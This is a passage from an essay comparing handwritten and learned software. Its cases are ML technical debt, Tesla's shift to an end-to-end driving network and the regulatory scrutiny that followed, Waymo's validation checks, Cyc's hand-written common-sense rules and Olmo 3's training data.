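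If they are right, comparing only the work up to the first release will overstate how much work learning saves. As an invented example, suppose that a written program takes 20 units of work to build and 80 to maintain. If learning cuts the building work to a fifth but adds 20% to the maintenance, the total is 4 + 96 = 100, the same as before. Sculley and colleagues gave no measurements of their own and admitted that technical debt has no strict metric. They drew on experience with such systems at Google, which is good evidence that the problems occur but gives little indication of how much work they add.

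### Entanglement in two weights

Sculley and colleagues summarised entanglement as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one input change, the best weights for all the others may change too. Changing the training settings or the selection of data can have the same effect.

One of their examples can be worked through with numbers. A company is moving from old product numbers to new ones and keeps both as features for the time being. For a product that has both, the two features always agree. Suppose ads start from a score of −4, and the data show that ads for this product deserve a score about 1 higher. Let *w*₁ be the weight of the old number and *w*₂ the weight of the new one. To keep the sums short, let training minimise

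(*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)² + 0.1(*w*₁² + *w*₂²).

The second term penalises large weights, much as weight decay did in the addition networks. Engineers call this regularisation. Setting both slopes to zero makes the weights equal and gives 2.1*w* = 1, so each weight is 0.476.

| Situation | Old number's weight | New number's weight | Added to the score | Predicted click probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
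| Both numbers present | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.952 | 4.5% |
| Old number deleted, model retrained | – | 0.909 | 0.909 | 4.3% |
| Old number stops arriving, model not retrained | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.476 | 2.9% |

Deleting the old number and retraining nearly doubles the weight of the new one, although the new number itself is unchanged. The prediction hardly changes. The last row shows the dangerous case. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, perhaps without knowing that the click predictor uses them, and the predicted value of every ad for the product falls by more than a third.

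Programmers can protect written software against this by dividing it into modules. Brooks thought the philosophy of modularization behind the programming language Ada was a greater advance than the language itself. A module exposes only what other parts of the program may rely on, so programmers can change the rest freely. If one written rule adds 1 to the score for the new number, it still adds 1 after someone deletes the rule for the old number. Stockfish's handwritten evaluation lacked this protection because its developers had tuned the values together. Fitting many numbers to a common result causes entanglement, and training fits billions of them.

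It also affects whole models. Suppose a system averages two predictors, one 2 points too high and the other 2 points too low. The average is right. If a team improves the first predictor to only 1 point too high, the average becomes half a point too low. Sculley and colleagues warned that such combinations can leave a team unable to improve any part without making the whole worse.

### Consumers, loops and borrowed data

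A model's output is easy to reuse. Another team may find click predictions in a log and start hiding any ad with a prediction below 2%. Sculley and colleagues called such a team an undeclared consumer. If the click team then discovers that its predictions are too high and lowers one ad's prediction from 2.3% to 1.9%, that ad disappears from a page the click team doesn't know about. Written programs have undeclared consumers too, and access controls help in both cases. A learned model makes the problem worse because its predictions shift whenever it retrains, so a threshold set by hand may be out of date by the next week.

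A feedback loop arises when a model influences the data that will train it. Suppose ad A has a true click rate of 3%, which the system has estimated correctly, and ad B has a true rate of 4%. Ad B gets only one click in its first 50 showings, so the system estimates its rate at 2%. A system that always shows the ad with the higher estimate will now show A for ever, and the estimate for B will never improve because nobody sees it. Such bad luck is common, since an ad with a true rate of 4% gets at most one click in 50 showings about 40% of the time. The usual remedy is to deliberately show some ads whose click rates are uncertain, which costs money now but gives the system better data. McMahan and colleagues devised an easily computed score of the model's uncertainty that could help manage this trade-off.

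In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other indirectly, through their effects on the world. For example, one program may choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews. When the first improves, people click on the reviews differently, and the second learns from those clicks. The two systems can also belong to different companies. A fault in one firm's trading model can change the prices that another firm's model learns from.

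Sculley and colleagues thought that dependencies on data cause more trouble than dependencies on code, mainly because they are harder to find. A compiler can list the functions that a program calls, but few teams had a tool that could list the data a model relied on. They divided these dependencies into unstable inputs and underused ones. Unstable inputs change over time. If a team corrects a faulty signal, every model that had learned to compensate for the fault gets worse, much as AIFS did when ECMWF improved the analysis it started from. The team can keep a frozen copy of the old signal, but then has to maintain both. Underused inputs, such as the old product number, add little to accuracy but can still harm the system if they fail. Engineers can look for them by removing one feature at a time and retraining. In the example, this test would show that the model can do without the old number,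 and also that it can do without the new one. An engineer who therefore removed both would leave the model unable to identify the product.

### Glue code, pipelines and configuration

Teams seldom write their own learning algorithm. They take a general package and write code to get data into it and predictions out of it. Sculley and colleagues called this "glue code" and estimated that it might make up 95% or more of a mature system, with the learning itself taking up no more than 5%. People have often repeated the figure as a finding, but it is a hedged estimate with no line count to support it. They used it to argue that writing a clean program of one's own may cost less than wrapping a package.

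A pipeline jungle is glue code that has grown without a plan. Each time someone finds a new source of data, a programmer adds another step that collects, merges or samples it, often through intermediate files. Eventually nobody can test one step without running all of them. Sculley and colleagues thought the only solution was to think about data collection as a whole, and sometimes to start again.

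Configuration is the set of choices that tell the system which features to use, which data to select and how to train. In a mature system it can run to many more lines than the code. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" gives examples of what it must account for: one feature was logged incorrectly from 14 to 17 September, another has no data before 7 October, and a third can't be used with a fourth because the pair would be too slow. A programmer could not deduce any of these facts from a general principle. Configuration therefore resembles the arbitrary complexity that Brooks blamed on other people's interfaces, except that much of it records the history of the team's own system.

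### What engineers report

All of this came from one company's advertising and search business, so it matters whether people elsewhere meet the same problems. Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019), in *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, interviewed 14 people at Microsoft, most of them senior, then sent a questionnaire to 4,195 members of the company's AI mailing lists. About 13% (551 people) replied. The researchers sorted the difficulties respondents named into categories and ranked the categories by how often people with little, medium and much experience of AI mentioned them.

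| Challenge | Low experience | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding, collecting, cleaning and managing data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Education and training | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Integrating AI into larger systems | 5 | 16 | 13 |
| Specification | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| AI tools | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Scale | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Changing, evaluating and deploying models | 15 | 6 | 4 |

Data problems ranked first in every group, and the most experienced people mentioned them 60% more often than the least experienced. Amershi and colleagues suggested that problems which fade with experience include the accidental complexity of working together, while those that affect everyone are more fundamental. The first claim is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow. Poor tools also rank higher among more experienced people, and they are a clear example of an accidental difficulty. Comparing people by experience shows which problems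 they can learn to live with, but experts may still complain about a problem that a better program would remove.

The respondents also confirmed that models are hard to keep modular. Amershi and colleagues reported that models can affect one another during training even when their builders meant to keep them separate. They also found models harder to reuse than ordinary code. A programmer can copy a library and edit it, but can't adapt a network to a new kind of input by editing its weights by hand. The network needs retraining, and perhaps new data that takes as much work to collect as the original set.

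For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who were applying AI in areas such as cancer diagnosis, farming and landslides. Of these, 23 were in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West African countries. The study was about data cascades, chains of events in which a problem with data causes harm much later. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project.

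The most common kind of cascade, which 54.7% reported, began when a model trained on clean data was used in the physical world. An eye disease detector failed because of specks of dust on the images, and wind moved the cameras of a system for detecting traffic violations. These faults could take two or three years to appear. Another kind, which 43.4% described, began because developers lacked knowledge of the field. One team in India predicted where poachers would strike, but wildlife patrols disputed the locations. Most past attacks were missing from the data, so the patrols might have guarded the wrong places and left others open.

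These percentages describe only the people in the study, not the industry as a whole. The researchers recruited participants partly through personal contacts, asked them specifically about data quality, and relied on their memories. The participants also worked where data are scarce, while a search company has more clicks than it can store. Still, their detailed accounts help show where the complexity goes. Sambasivan and colleagues considered the cascades often avoidable, which suggests that the difficulty is accidental. But avoiding the poaching cascade required knowing where attacks had happened, and any program for directing patrols would need that knowledge, whether it was written by hand or learned from data.

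### Equal scores, different programs

Both product numbers received equal weight in the earlier example because the penalty was on the squares of the weights. Suppose the designer had penalised their sizes instead, with the term 0.1(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂|). The best total weight is then 0.95, and every way of dividing it between two non-negative weights is equally good. Training might put all of it on the old number or all of it on the new one, depending on where the search began. These two programs give the same answer on every example in which both numbers appear, so no test drawn from the same data can distinguish them. When the old numbers stop arriving, the first program's prediction falls to 1.8% and the second's stays at 4.5%.

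*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports the same thing in large networks. The researchers trained groups of networks that differed only in the random seed. Networks within a group scored almost equally on ordinary test data, but their scores varied more on stress tests, which imitate particular conditions that a network may meet in use. For instance, networks that screened photographs of the retina for disease differed more from one another on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. Similar differences appeared in networks for recognising objects, examining skin and processing language.

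The networks differed in how much worse they did with an unfamiliar camera, so each must have learned its own way of reading the pictures. If they had all got worse by the same amount, a lack of suitable data would have explained it. Making a screening program requires deciding which signs of disease it should rely on and which peculiarities of a camera it should ignore. The training pictures contained no case in which this choice mattered, and the objective rewarded all the options equally, so the seed determined the choice. The choice between the Clock and the Pizza did no harm because both methods worked, but some of the choices here will fail on some patients.

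A team can make the decision itself by adding pictures from other cameras, or by testing for the condition and rejecting the networks that fail. Either way, someone must first think of the condition. Each stress test adds to the specification a requirement that the original data and objective left out.

### Essential to what?

It would be useful to know how much of the work around a model is essential to the problem. In *A Tale of Two Systems*, Ferreira (2025) argues that learned systems have high essential complexity because they need extra components to process data and handle models, and that these components also create more opportunities for accidental complexity. He plans to measure both kinds of complexity. So far he has drawn the architecture of two systems in a common notation, one that checks speech for signs of respiratory insufficiency and one that looks for suspicious behaviour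 by ships. In *A Metrics-Oriented Architectural Model to Characterize Complexity on Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, Ferreira (2025) sets out the general plan, with a reference architecture that sorts components into six groups. Neither paper reports any measurements yet.

As evidence that complexity troubles engineers, Ferreira cites a study by Shankar and colleagues, who interviewed 18 engineers and found that they "expressed an aversion to complexity". Presumably most engineers would say so about any system. Ferreira also cites an older, more specific study, in which Hill and colleagues spoke to 11 developers, some of whom said that debugging a learned system was like magic or voodoo.

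Ferreira's classification is doubtful even on his own definition, which follows Brooks's. The problem in advertising requires a good estimate of the probability of a click. A program that turns logs into training examples serves the method engineers chose to produce that estimate, so it is accidental unless learning itself is part of the task. Ferreira is right that no one can currently leave such components out, but a difficulty can be unavoidable with present methods and still not belong to the problem, as machine code was for programmers in 1950.

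Imagining a click predictor written by hand helps to sort the remaining difficulties into essential and accidental, even though nobody has a good one. Its programmers would still have to cope with changing product numbers, changing tastes, and the fact that an ad nobody sees gets no clicks, so those difficulties are plausibly essential. The programmers would have fewer weights to entangle and no need to convert data for a training package. They would also choose which product number to rely on, whereas a trained model can come to rely on one without anyone noticing that there was a choice.

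### What better tools have removed

Google removed some of the accidental complexity by building an index that recorded which of its hundreds of active models used each of thousands of input signals. When a signal became obsolete, engineers could find every model that depended on it and replace the signal. A 2016 blog post about the click paper, also titled *Ad Click Prediction*, quotes the engineers' report that the index regularly let a team "safely delete thousands of lines of feature-related code per quarter". Since teams could delete this code safely, it wasn't essential. The index doesn't disentangle the weights, but it would have shown which models still used the old product numbers before those numbers disappeared.

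In 2015 Sculley and colleagues complained that engineers had no agreed way to describe a stream of data, a model or a prediction. Shared software libraries have since supplied working conventions for much of this, and by 2019 some of the Microsoft teams had automated the steps from data to finished product and labelled each model with the data and code that produced it. Pretrained models have further reduced the work. A team that wants to detect pedestrians can start with a network trained on general images and train it further on its own smaller collection. For many text tasks, a team can now write instructions to a language model without designing features or training a model.

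The problems that practitioners kept reporting are mostly of another kind. Nine years after the first paper, Anil, Gadanho and colleagues (2022) described Google's search-ads predictor again in *On the Factory Floor*. They stressed efficiency, reproducibility, calibration and the attribution of credit as concerns that go well beyond accuracy. The 2013 system already had a separate layer of code for calibration. Better tools had evidently not removed the need to check that events predicted with 3% probability happen 3% of the time, and an auction would need the same check if a hand-written program made the predictions.

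Tools can also add work by making people more ambitious. Dittmer, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating the challenges in creating complex data systems*, argue that powerful tools reduce accidental complexity but not intrinsic complexity, and so make it easier to build systems that are intrinsically hard to manage. A system with *n* components has up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 interacting pairs, which is 45 for 10 components and 4,950 for 100. Like Brooks, Dittmer and colleagues recommend growing a system one component at a time, so that each step adds at most *n* new interactions. The total number of pairs is the same, but a team that sees a failure after adding one component knows where to start looking.

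Pretrained models also bring back one of the problems from 2015, because a product built on another company's language model depends on an input that its engineers don't control. When the supplier releases a better version, instructions that the team had adjusted to suit the old model may stop working, just as correcting a faulty signal disrupted the models trained on it. Training the model further on the team's examples gives more control, but can also change its behaviour in unintended ways. The team has far less code to maintain than Google's advertising engineers had, but it still needs tests that specify what the product should do.

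## Driving: traffic rules moved from code into example selection

Traffic law sets some of a driving program's requirements in advance. A driver must stop at a stop sign and must not enter a junction on a red light. But the law leaves out most of what makes someone a competent driver, such as how much room to give a cyclist on a wet road, and people learn that by practice. Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, accelerates and brakes, but despite its name, a person must watch the road and remains responsible for obeying the law. Up to version 11, programmers wrote the part that decided how to drive. In version 12, Tesla replaced that part with a neural network trained on videos of people driving, so the car's obedience to a traffic rule then depended largely on which videos the company chose.

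### From version 11 to version 12

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, demonstrated version 12 in a live video in August 2023. He said that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ and that version 12 had "basically none of that" (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*). According to Musk, no line of code in version 12 told the car what a roundabout was, or to slow down for a speed bump. Version 11 already used neural networks to recognise lanes, vehicles and signs in the camera images, but written code decided what to do about them. Version 12 is trained end-to-end, which means that training covers the whole path from images to driving.

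The first customers to receive version 12 could use the new network only on city streets. *Tesla’s New FSD Beta Is a Make-or-Break Bet on AI* (Chen) quotes the release notes, which describe "a single end-to-end neural network trained on millions of video clips". Highway driving followed at the end of September 2024, according to *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving* (Hetzner, 2025). Until then, version 12 still relied on handwritten rules on the highway.

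Nobody outside Tesla can confirm the line counts, because the company doesn't publish the code. FSD is known to include more than the network that drives. It issues alerts, monitors the driver's attention, and has a system that should notice when glare or fog has impaired the cameras. The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), examined that system in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The public record doesn't show how much of this people wrote by hand. In a *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold the marked parts of its answers about the visibility problem. The public file on that investigation held 55 documents, nearly all of them fully redacted or requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. Tesla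 hasn't published the number of weights either, so outsiders can't compare the sizes of the written and learned versions, as they can for addition and weather forecasting.

### What the rules could not cover

The best argument for the change is that streets produce more situations than programmers can list. Chen gives the example of an emergency vehicle that takes up half the street. A rule against crossing the centre line would leave the car stuck behind it. Programmers can add an exception for stationary obstacles, but then they need another for an obstacle about to move off, and another for a firefighter waving traffic back. If 20 features of a scene can each be present or absent, there are 2²⁰ possible scenes, or just over a million. No team can consider them one at a time, and a rule added for one scene may cause a mistake in another.

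A network can learn from what people did in similar scenes, even if those people could not state the rule they followed. Ng's claim that learning reduces essential complexity is most plausible for this kind of problem. But a situation too rare for programmers to foresee may also be rare in the videos. Musk said during the demonstration that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve driving, so somebody has to find good examples.

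Drivers who had used both versions often reported that version 12 drove more smoothly. One would expect this of a program trained on human braking and steering, because handwritten rules can make a car change its behaviour abruptly when a measurement crosses a threshold. But these reports are impressions, and the available numbers don't isolate the effect of the change.

In January 2025 Musk praised figures that Tesla owners had volunteered to a tracking website. In those figures, drivers went 724 highway miles between critical interventions with version 13.2, up from 85 with the various releases of version 12.5. Hetzner points out that some of the 12.5 releases came before Tesla replaced the highway code, and that the improvement looks much more gradual if one counts only the later releases. In cities, where both versions used the network, the distance rose from 21 miles to 40. Tesla has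 never released its own data.

### The rolling stop in written code

In October 2020 Tesla gave its testers a function called "rolling stop", which let the car pass a stop sign without stopping. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which the company had to file with NHTSA, lists the conditions almost as a programmer would. The car could roll through only if all of the following were true:

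- the driver's chosen profile had the function switched on;
- the car was approaching an all-way stop, a junction where traffic from every direction has a stop sign;
- it was travelling below 5.6 miles per hour;
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the junction;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there;
- it had sufficient visibility;
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

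If any condition failed, the car was to stop completely. The threshold of 5.6 miles per hour equals 9 kilometres per hour, or 2.5 metres per second, so somebody probably chose a round metric number. Judging what was "relevant" or "sufficient" was more difficult, and neural networks probably made some of those judgements even then.

Most US states require a full stop (The Drive). After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 cars and disabled the function in its next software release. Tesla knew of no collisions caused by the function. Musk said there were "no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 miles per hour and continued only if the way was clear (Insurance Journal, 2022).

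The recall was easy to carry out because the behaviour was a named function with a threshold and a switch. NHTSA could object to that function, and Tesla could remove it without redesigning how the car turned left or changed lanes.

### The same rule as a choice of examples

During the 2023 demonstration, the car slowed at a stop sign but drove over the painted line without stopping. Elluswamy said that, in data Tesla had analysed, only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. Tesla has not published the data, and the percentage must depend on what the analysts counted as stopping. If the figure is right, a network that copies people faithfully will roll through almost every stop sign. Musk said that Tesla had trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted.

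One way to do this is to make the rare full stops count for more in training. Take 1,000 clips of cars at stop signs, of which 5 show a full stop and 995 a rolling one. For the two groups to have equal influence, each full stop must count 995/5 = 199 times as much as each rolling stop. In general, if full stops make up a fraction *f* of the clips and each one counts *k* times, their share of the training weight is

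*s* = *kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*),

so a designer who wants a share *s* must choose

*k* = *s*(1 − *f*) / ((1 − *s*)*f*).

With *f* = 0.005 and *s* = 0.5, this gives 199. A share of 90% requires a *k* of 1,791.

Equal influence does not ensure that the car stops. Suppose every rolling driver slows to 4 miles per hour and the network predicts the lowest speed. If the objective is squared error, the best prediction is the weighted mean, as it was for the wind at the two harbours, and that mean is above zero. A network could instead learn the probability of each kind of stop, and the car could choose between them at random with those probabilities.

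| Weight of each full stop | Share of training weight | Lowest speed predicted with squared error | Full stops if the car chooses at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 3.98 mph | 0.5% |
| 199 | 50% | 2.00 mph | 50% |
| 1,791 | 90% | 0.40 mph | 90% |
| 19,701 | 99% | 0.04 mph | 99% |

A third design would always take the more probable option, so any weight above 199 would make the car stop every time. The same selection of clips can therefore produce a car that creeps, one that stops at some signs and rolls through others, or one that always stops, and someone who chooses the weight without knowing the objective can't tell which it will be.

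A network may also learn the wrong lesson from the few full stops. People often stop completely because another car is coming. If most of the five clips show that, a network could learn to stop for traffic and ignore the sign, and it would fit those clips as well as one that had learned to obey the sign. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found in image networks. To rule it out, Tesla would need clips of drivers who stopped at empty junctions. But such drivers may be unusually cautious in other ways, so giving their clips more weight could also make the car hesitate at roundabouts.

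Tesla has not explained how it trained the car to obey stop signs. It could have discarded clips of rolling stops, recorded more full stops or added a penalty to the training objective. Each method requires somebody to decide how strongly the law should override what drivers usually do. Tesla's programmers faced the same design decision in 2020 when they wrote the rolling-stop function. If nobody sets a weight, every clip counts equally and the car adopts the habits of the drivers in the videos, even if no one at Tesla intended that.

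The question of whether to follow the law or common practice is plausibly essential, because it arises in both designs. The numbers 5.6 and 199 are specific to how each program represents the answer. A lawyer could read the first number and see what it allowed, but someone has to train the network and test the car to learn what the second does.

### Checking a requirement that has no line of code

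Car engineers had a procedure for checking written software long before version 12. The international standard ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers hazards caused by faults in a car's electronics and software. Engineers identify the hazards, derive safety requirements from them, assign each requirement to a component, and record the tests that show the component meets it. If programmers had written a stop-sign function, a reviewer could trace the requirement to the lines of code that implement it.

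Rick Salay, Rodrigo Queiroz and Krzysztof Czarnecki examined how well machine learning fits this procedure in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017). They found that the standard assumes a complete specification for each component, whereas a training set is necessarily incomplete. Many of the techniques it recommended also assumed that people had written the code as a sequence of instructions. Statement coverage, for example, measures how much of the code the tests have run. Testing a network on one photograph may run every line of its code, so full coverage doesn't show that the testing was thorough. The researchers recommended giving learned components partial specifications where complete ones were impossible. They advised against end-to-end learning because the standard depends on dividing a system into components with their own requirements.

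Later standards address some of these gaps. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs without any fault, as when a program works as built but misreads a sign against a low sun. Engineers search for conditions that trigger such mistakes and test the car in them. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles and extends safety requirements to the data. A team following it would list the examples it needs, such as full stops at empty junctions, in rain and at partly hidden signs, then check that the dataset contains them. Under UL 4600, an American standard, developers prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a vehicle is acceptably safe. US federal law does not require carmakers to follow any of these standards.

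The standards bring back a written specification alongside the network, but only testing can show whether the network meets it. Suppose a team wants 95% confidence that a car fails to stop at fewer than one sign in 1,000. At a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000, the chance of *n* successful stops in a row is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at about *n* = 3,000. The team therefore needs about 3,000 stops without a failure, at signs representative of those customers will meet. It can run many of these stops in simulation, but it should repeat the tests after retraining, because new clips of roundabouts may have changed what the car does at stop signs.

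A written function would let engineers test sign detection separately from the car's response, and a change elsewhere in the code would be less likely to affect either. Engineers would still need road tests, because the function can act only on the signs that the car detects.

### The investigation into traffic violations

NHTSA opened an investigation on 7 October 2025 into whether FSD breaks traffic law. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and reports 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. Most reports concerned cars that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes. In some of the red-light crashes, the car appeared to stop completely and then drive on while the light was still red. By 3 December NHTSA had 62 complaints from the public, 14 crash reports that Tesla was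 required to file, and 4 media reports, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) to Tesla.

Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there, but did not explain how. Correcting an error in the map would affect only that junction, while retraining the network could change the car's behaviour anywhere.

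With no rule to inspect, NHTSA's investigators asked for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the violation, with the signals and signs the system perceived, the manoeuvre it planned and the warnings it gave. They also asked how FSD resolves conflicts between its map and its cameras. In a program with written control code, an engineer can trace how the detected colour of a light led to the decision to brake. With an end-to-end network, the car may display a red light on the driver's screen, but the display doesn't show whether that detection influenced the braking. Claude's explanation of its addition raised a similar problem.

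Even counting the violations takes a lot of work. Tesla told NHTSA that searching its records for words people might use to describe a violation returned many unrelated items. In January 2026, people still had to read 8,313 records, at about 300 a day (NHTSA, 2026). In March, the agency gave Tesla until 13 April to answer its questions about tests and software changes (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026). UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* mentioned the investigation in October 2026 but reported no outcome. The petition in its headline is separate and concerns about 1,000 of Tesla's driverless taxis.

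The investigation does not show that the written code was safer, because it covers software labelled both "Beta" and "Supervised" and so does not separate the two designs. It also does not compare violations with miles driven, although NHTSA has asked Tesla for the mileage. The written program had similar faults. In February 2023, before any customer had version 12, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars because FSD could behave unsafely at junctions. Fortune (2023) lists examples that include going straight on from a turn-only lane and failing to stop completely. Tesla had agreed a year earlier to remove the rolling-stop function, so deleting the code that permitted a behaviour had not been enough to prevent it.

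Individual crashes don't settle the comparison either. In July 2025 a Tesla ran a stop sign in New Jersey and hit another car, killing its driver. According to *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla reported to NHTSA that a driver-assistance system was on. But the company redacted parts of the report, and it is unclear whether the system was FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance program.

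### Waymo's separate checks

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, also relies heavily on learning but keeps more internal structure. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model that combines data from cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar. Waymo's engineers can train its parts together, as in an end-to-end system. The model also produces explicit descriptions of objects, their properties and the road layout, which engineers can use to test the system and check its decisions while the car is driving. A separate validation layer in the car checks the path that the learned system generates.

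Such a layer puts a requirement back in a specific place in the program. For example, it could reject any path that crosses the line at a stop sign before the car has fully stopped, whatever the drivers in the training data did. Engineers could test that check with invented paths and leave it unchanged when they retrain the network. Waymo has published little about how much of the layer people wrote by hand, so its design does not show how many such rules a driverless car needs.

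Separate checks bring back some of the difficulty that led Tesla to abandon its rules. A check that forbids crossing the centre line would trap the car behind the emergency vehicle, so it needs exceptions too. Still, writing a check is easier than writing a complete driving program, because recognising an unacceptable path is usually simpler than finding a good one.

Waymo has also studied a more purely end-to-end design. In 2024 it described EMMA, a research model that uses a large language model to turn camera images directly into a planned path. Waymo's researchers acknowledged that EMMA could process only a few frames at a time, did not use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computation.

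Explicit descriptions and a separate validation layer have not guaranteed that Waymo's cars obey the law. In December 2025 the company recalled its software because its taxis had driven past stopped school buses, which is generally illegal in the United States while the bus's red lights are flashing. A validation layer can enforce this rule only if somebody has included it and the car recognises that the bus has stopped to let children on or off.

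## General knowledge: Cyc's handwritten facts and a language model's weights

A driving program needs everyday knowledge about one part of life, for example that children may run out from behind a stopped bus. A program that answers questions on any subject needs such knowledge about nearly everything, and nobody has a list of what it should include. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to write this knowledge down by hand, in a system called Cyc. Language models now acquire much of the same knowledge by learning to predict text. Cyc and a language model do somewhat different jobs, so the comparison is looser than the one between Stockfish's two evaluations. But both must hold an enormous number of facts, which makes them a good test of whether a learned program is hard to read because of the facts it holds or because of how it stores them.

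### A million rules by hand

Lenat had earlier written programs that searched for new mathematical ideas, and they soon ran out of them. He concluded that a machine needs a broad stock of common sense before it can go on learning. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, likens the result to an expert system whose field is all everyday objects and actions. Its authors wrote down what textbooks leave out because every reader already knows it. One of their assertions is that you have to be awake to eat. In ordinary logical notation, for every person *p* and time *t*,

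Eating(*p*, *t*) → Awake(*p*, *t*).

The inference engine combines such rules with particular facts. If one record lists Ann as eating lunch at noon, the rule implies that she was awake then. If another record lists her as under anaesthetic at noon, and a second rule states that nobody under anaesthetic is awake, the two records conflict. Lenat had a working prototype that searched databases for contradictions like this, such as an employee whose hiring date came before their date of birth.

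Most everyday rules have exceptions. You can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. In a dark room you can see neither, and a heart surgeon can see the heart. Each assertion in Cyc was therefore true only by default and belonged to one or more contexts, which are sets of shared assumptions. The rule about noses belongs to a context in which people can see and there is enough light. By 1995 Cyc had hundreds of contexts for situations such as weddings, camping trips and shopping in a supermarket.

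The Cyc team originally gave each assertion a number for how certain it was. In systems that use such numbers, people end up adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place so that one rule overrides another, which also changes how that rule compares with all the rest. Lenat found this unmanageable with dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. His team escaped this entanglement by replacing most of the numbers with explicit statements that one assertion is less likely than another. Training a neural network instead sets billions of interdependent numbers together, which no group of people could do by hand.

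Cyc's developers had fewer facts to write by hand because the system could infer others by logic. Cyc contained about a thousand occupations. One general rule stated that any two of them are more or less unrelated unless one is a kind of the other, and about a thousand short rules placed the occupations in a hierarchy, with surgeons under doctors, for example. Without the general rule, the developers would have needed about a million more statements, such as that surgeons are rarely masons and doctors are rarely plumbers.

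By 1995, Cyc's first million or so handwritten assertions had taken a person-century, or about 12 minutes each at 2,000 working hours a year. Yuxi Liu's retrospective, *Cyc*, puts the totals after 40 years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, which comes to 8 minutes and about $7 a rule. Lenat had expected the time per rule to fall much more steeply. He intended the first million assertions to give Cyc enough knowledge to read ordinary text from the mid-1990s and collect the rest with little help. The totals presumably include work other than writing rules, so the comparison is crude, but it gives no sign that Cyc ever reached that stage.

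Cyc found customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how the system spotted a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. Before each job, the company's staff interviewed experts and read the customer's documents, the same work that Brooks had noted in expert systems. Liu found no evidence that Cyc's common sense gave it an advantage over conventional products, and no results on public benchmarks. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but had never managed to use it himself.

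People wrote Cyc's rules one at a time, and nearly all of them are probably true. But common sense has no measure of success like winning at chess, so the writers had little evidence of which missing facts mattered most.

### Learning common sense from text

Lenat considered machine learning a "free-lunch" tactic and thought it could not come first. He argued that statistics about words can't settle what some pronouns refer to. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence," "they" refers to the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated," it refers to the demonstrators. Lenat thought the choice was trivial for anyone who knows a few things about police and demonstrators.

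A language model's objective doesn't mention police, or any other subject. Its makers divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of *p*, its error there is

−log₂ *p*,

and training reduces the average error. A probability of one half costs 1 bit and a probability of one eighth costs 3. Suppose a story runs "He fell asleep at the table, and his soup went cold." A network that has learned nothing about sleep and meals might give "cold" a probability of 1/64, which costs 6 bits. One that has learned that sleeping people don't eat might give it 1/2, at a cost of 1 bit. Hardly anyone writes that you have to be awake to eat, but many sentences are easier to predict for a program that has somehow stored it.

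Most companies keep the details of their training secret, but the Allen Institute for AI published nearly everything about its Olmo 3 models, including the data, the code and many intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger base model, with 32 billion weights, scored 90.3% on WinoGrande, a set of puzzles much like Lenat's, where guessing would score 50%. Lenat may well have been right that the answers depend on knowing about the world, but nobody had to write that knowledge out as rules before the model could answer.

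### What people decided for Olmo 3

The people who made Olmo 3 wrote no rules about eating or tyres. They decided what the network would read, and how many times.

| Source | Tokens collected | Tokens in the training mix | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% |
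| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% |
| Scientific papers with their formulas | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% |
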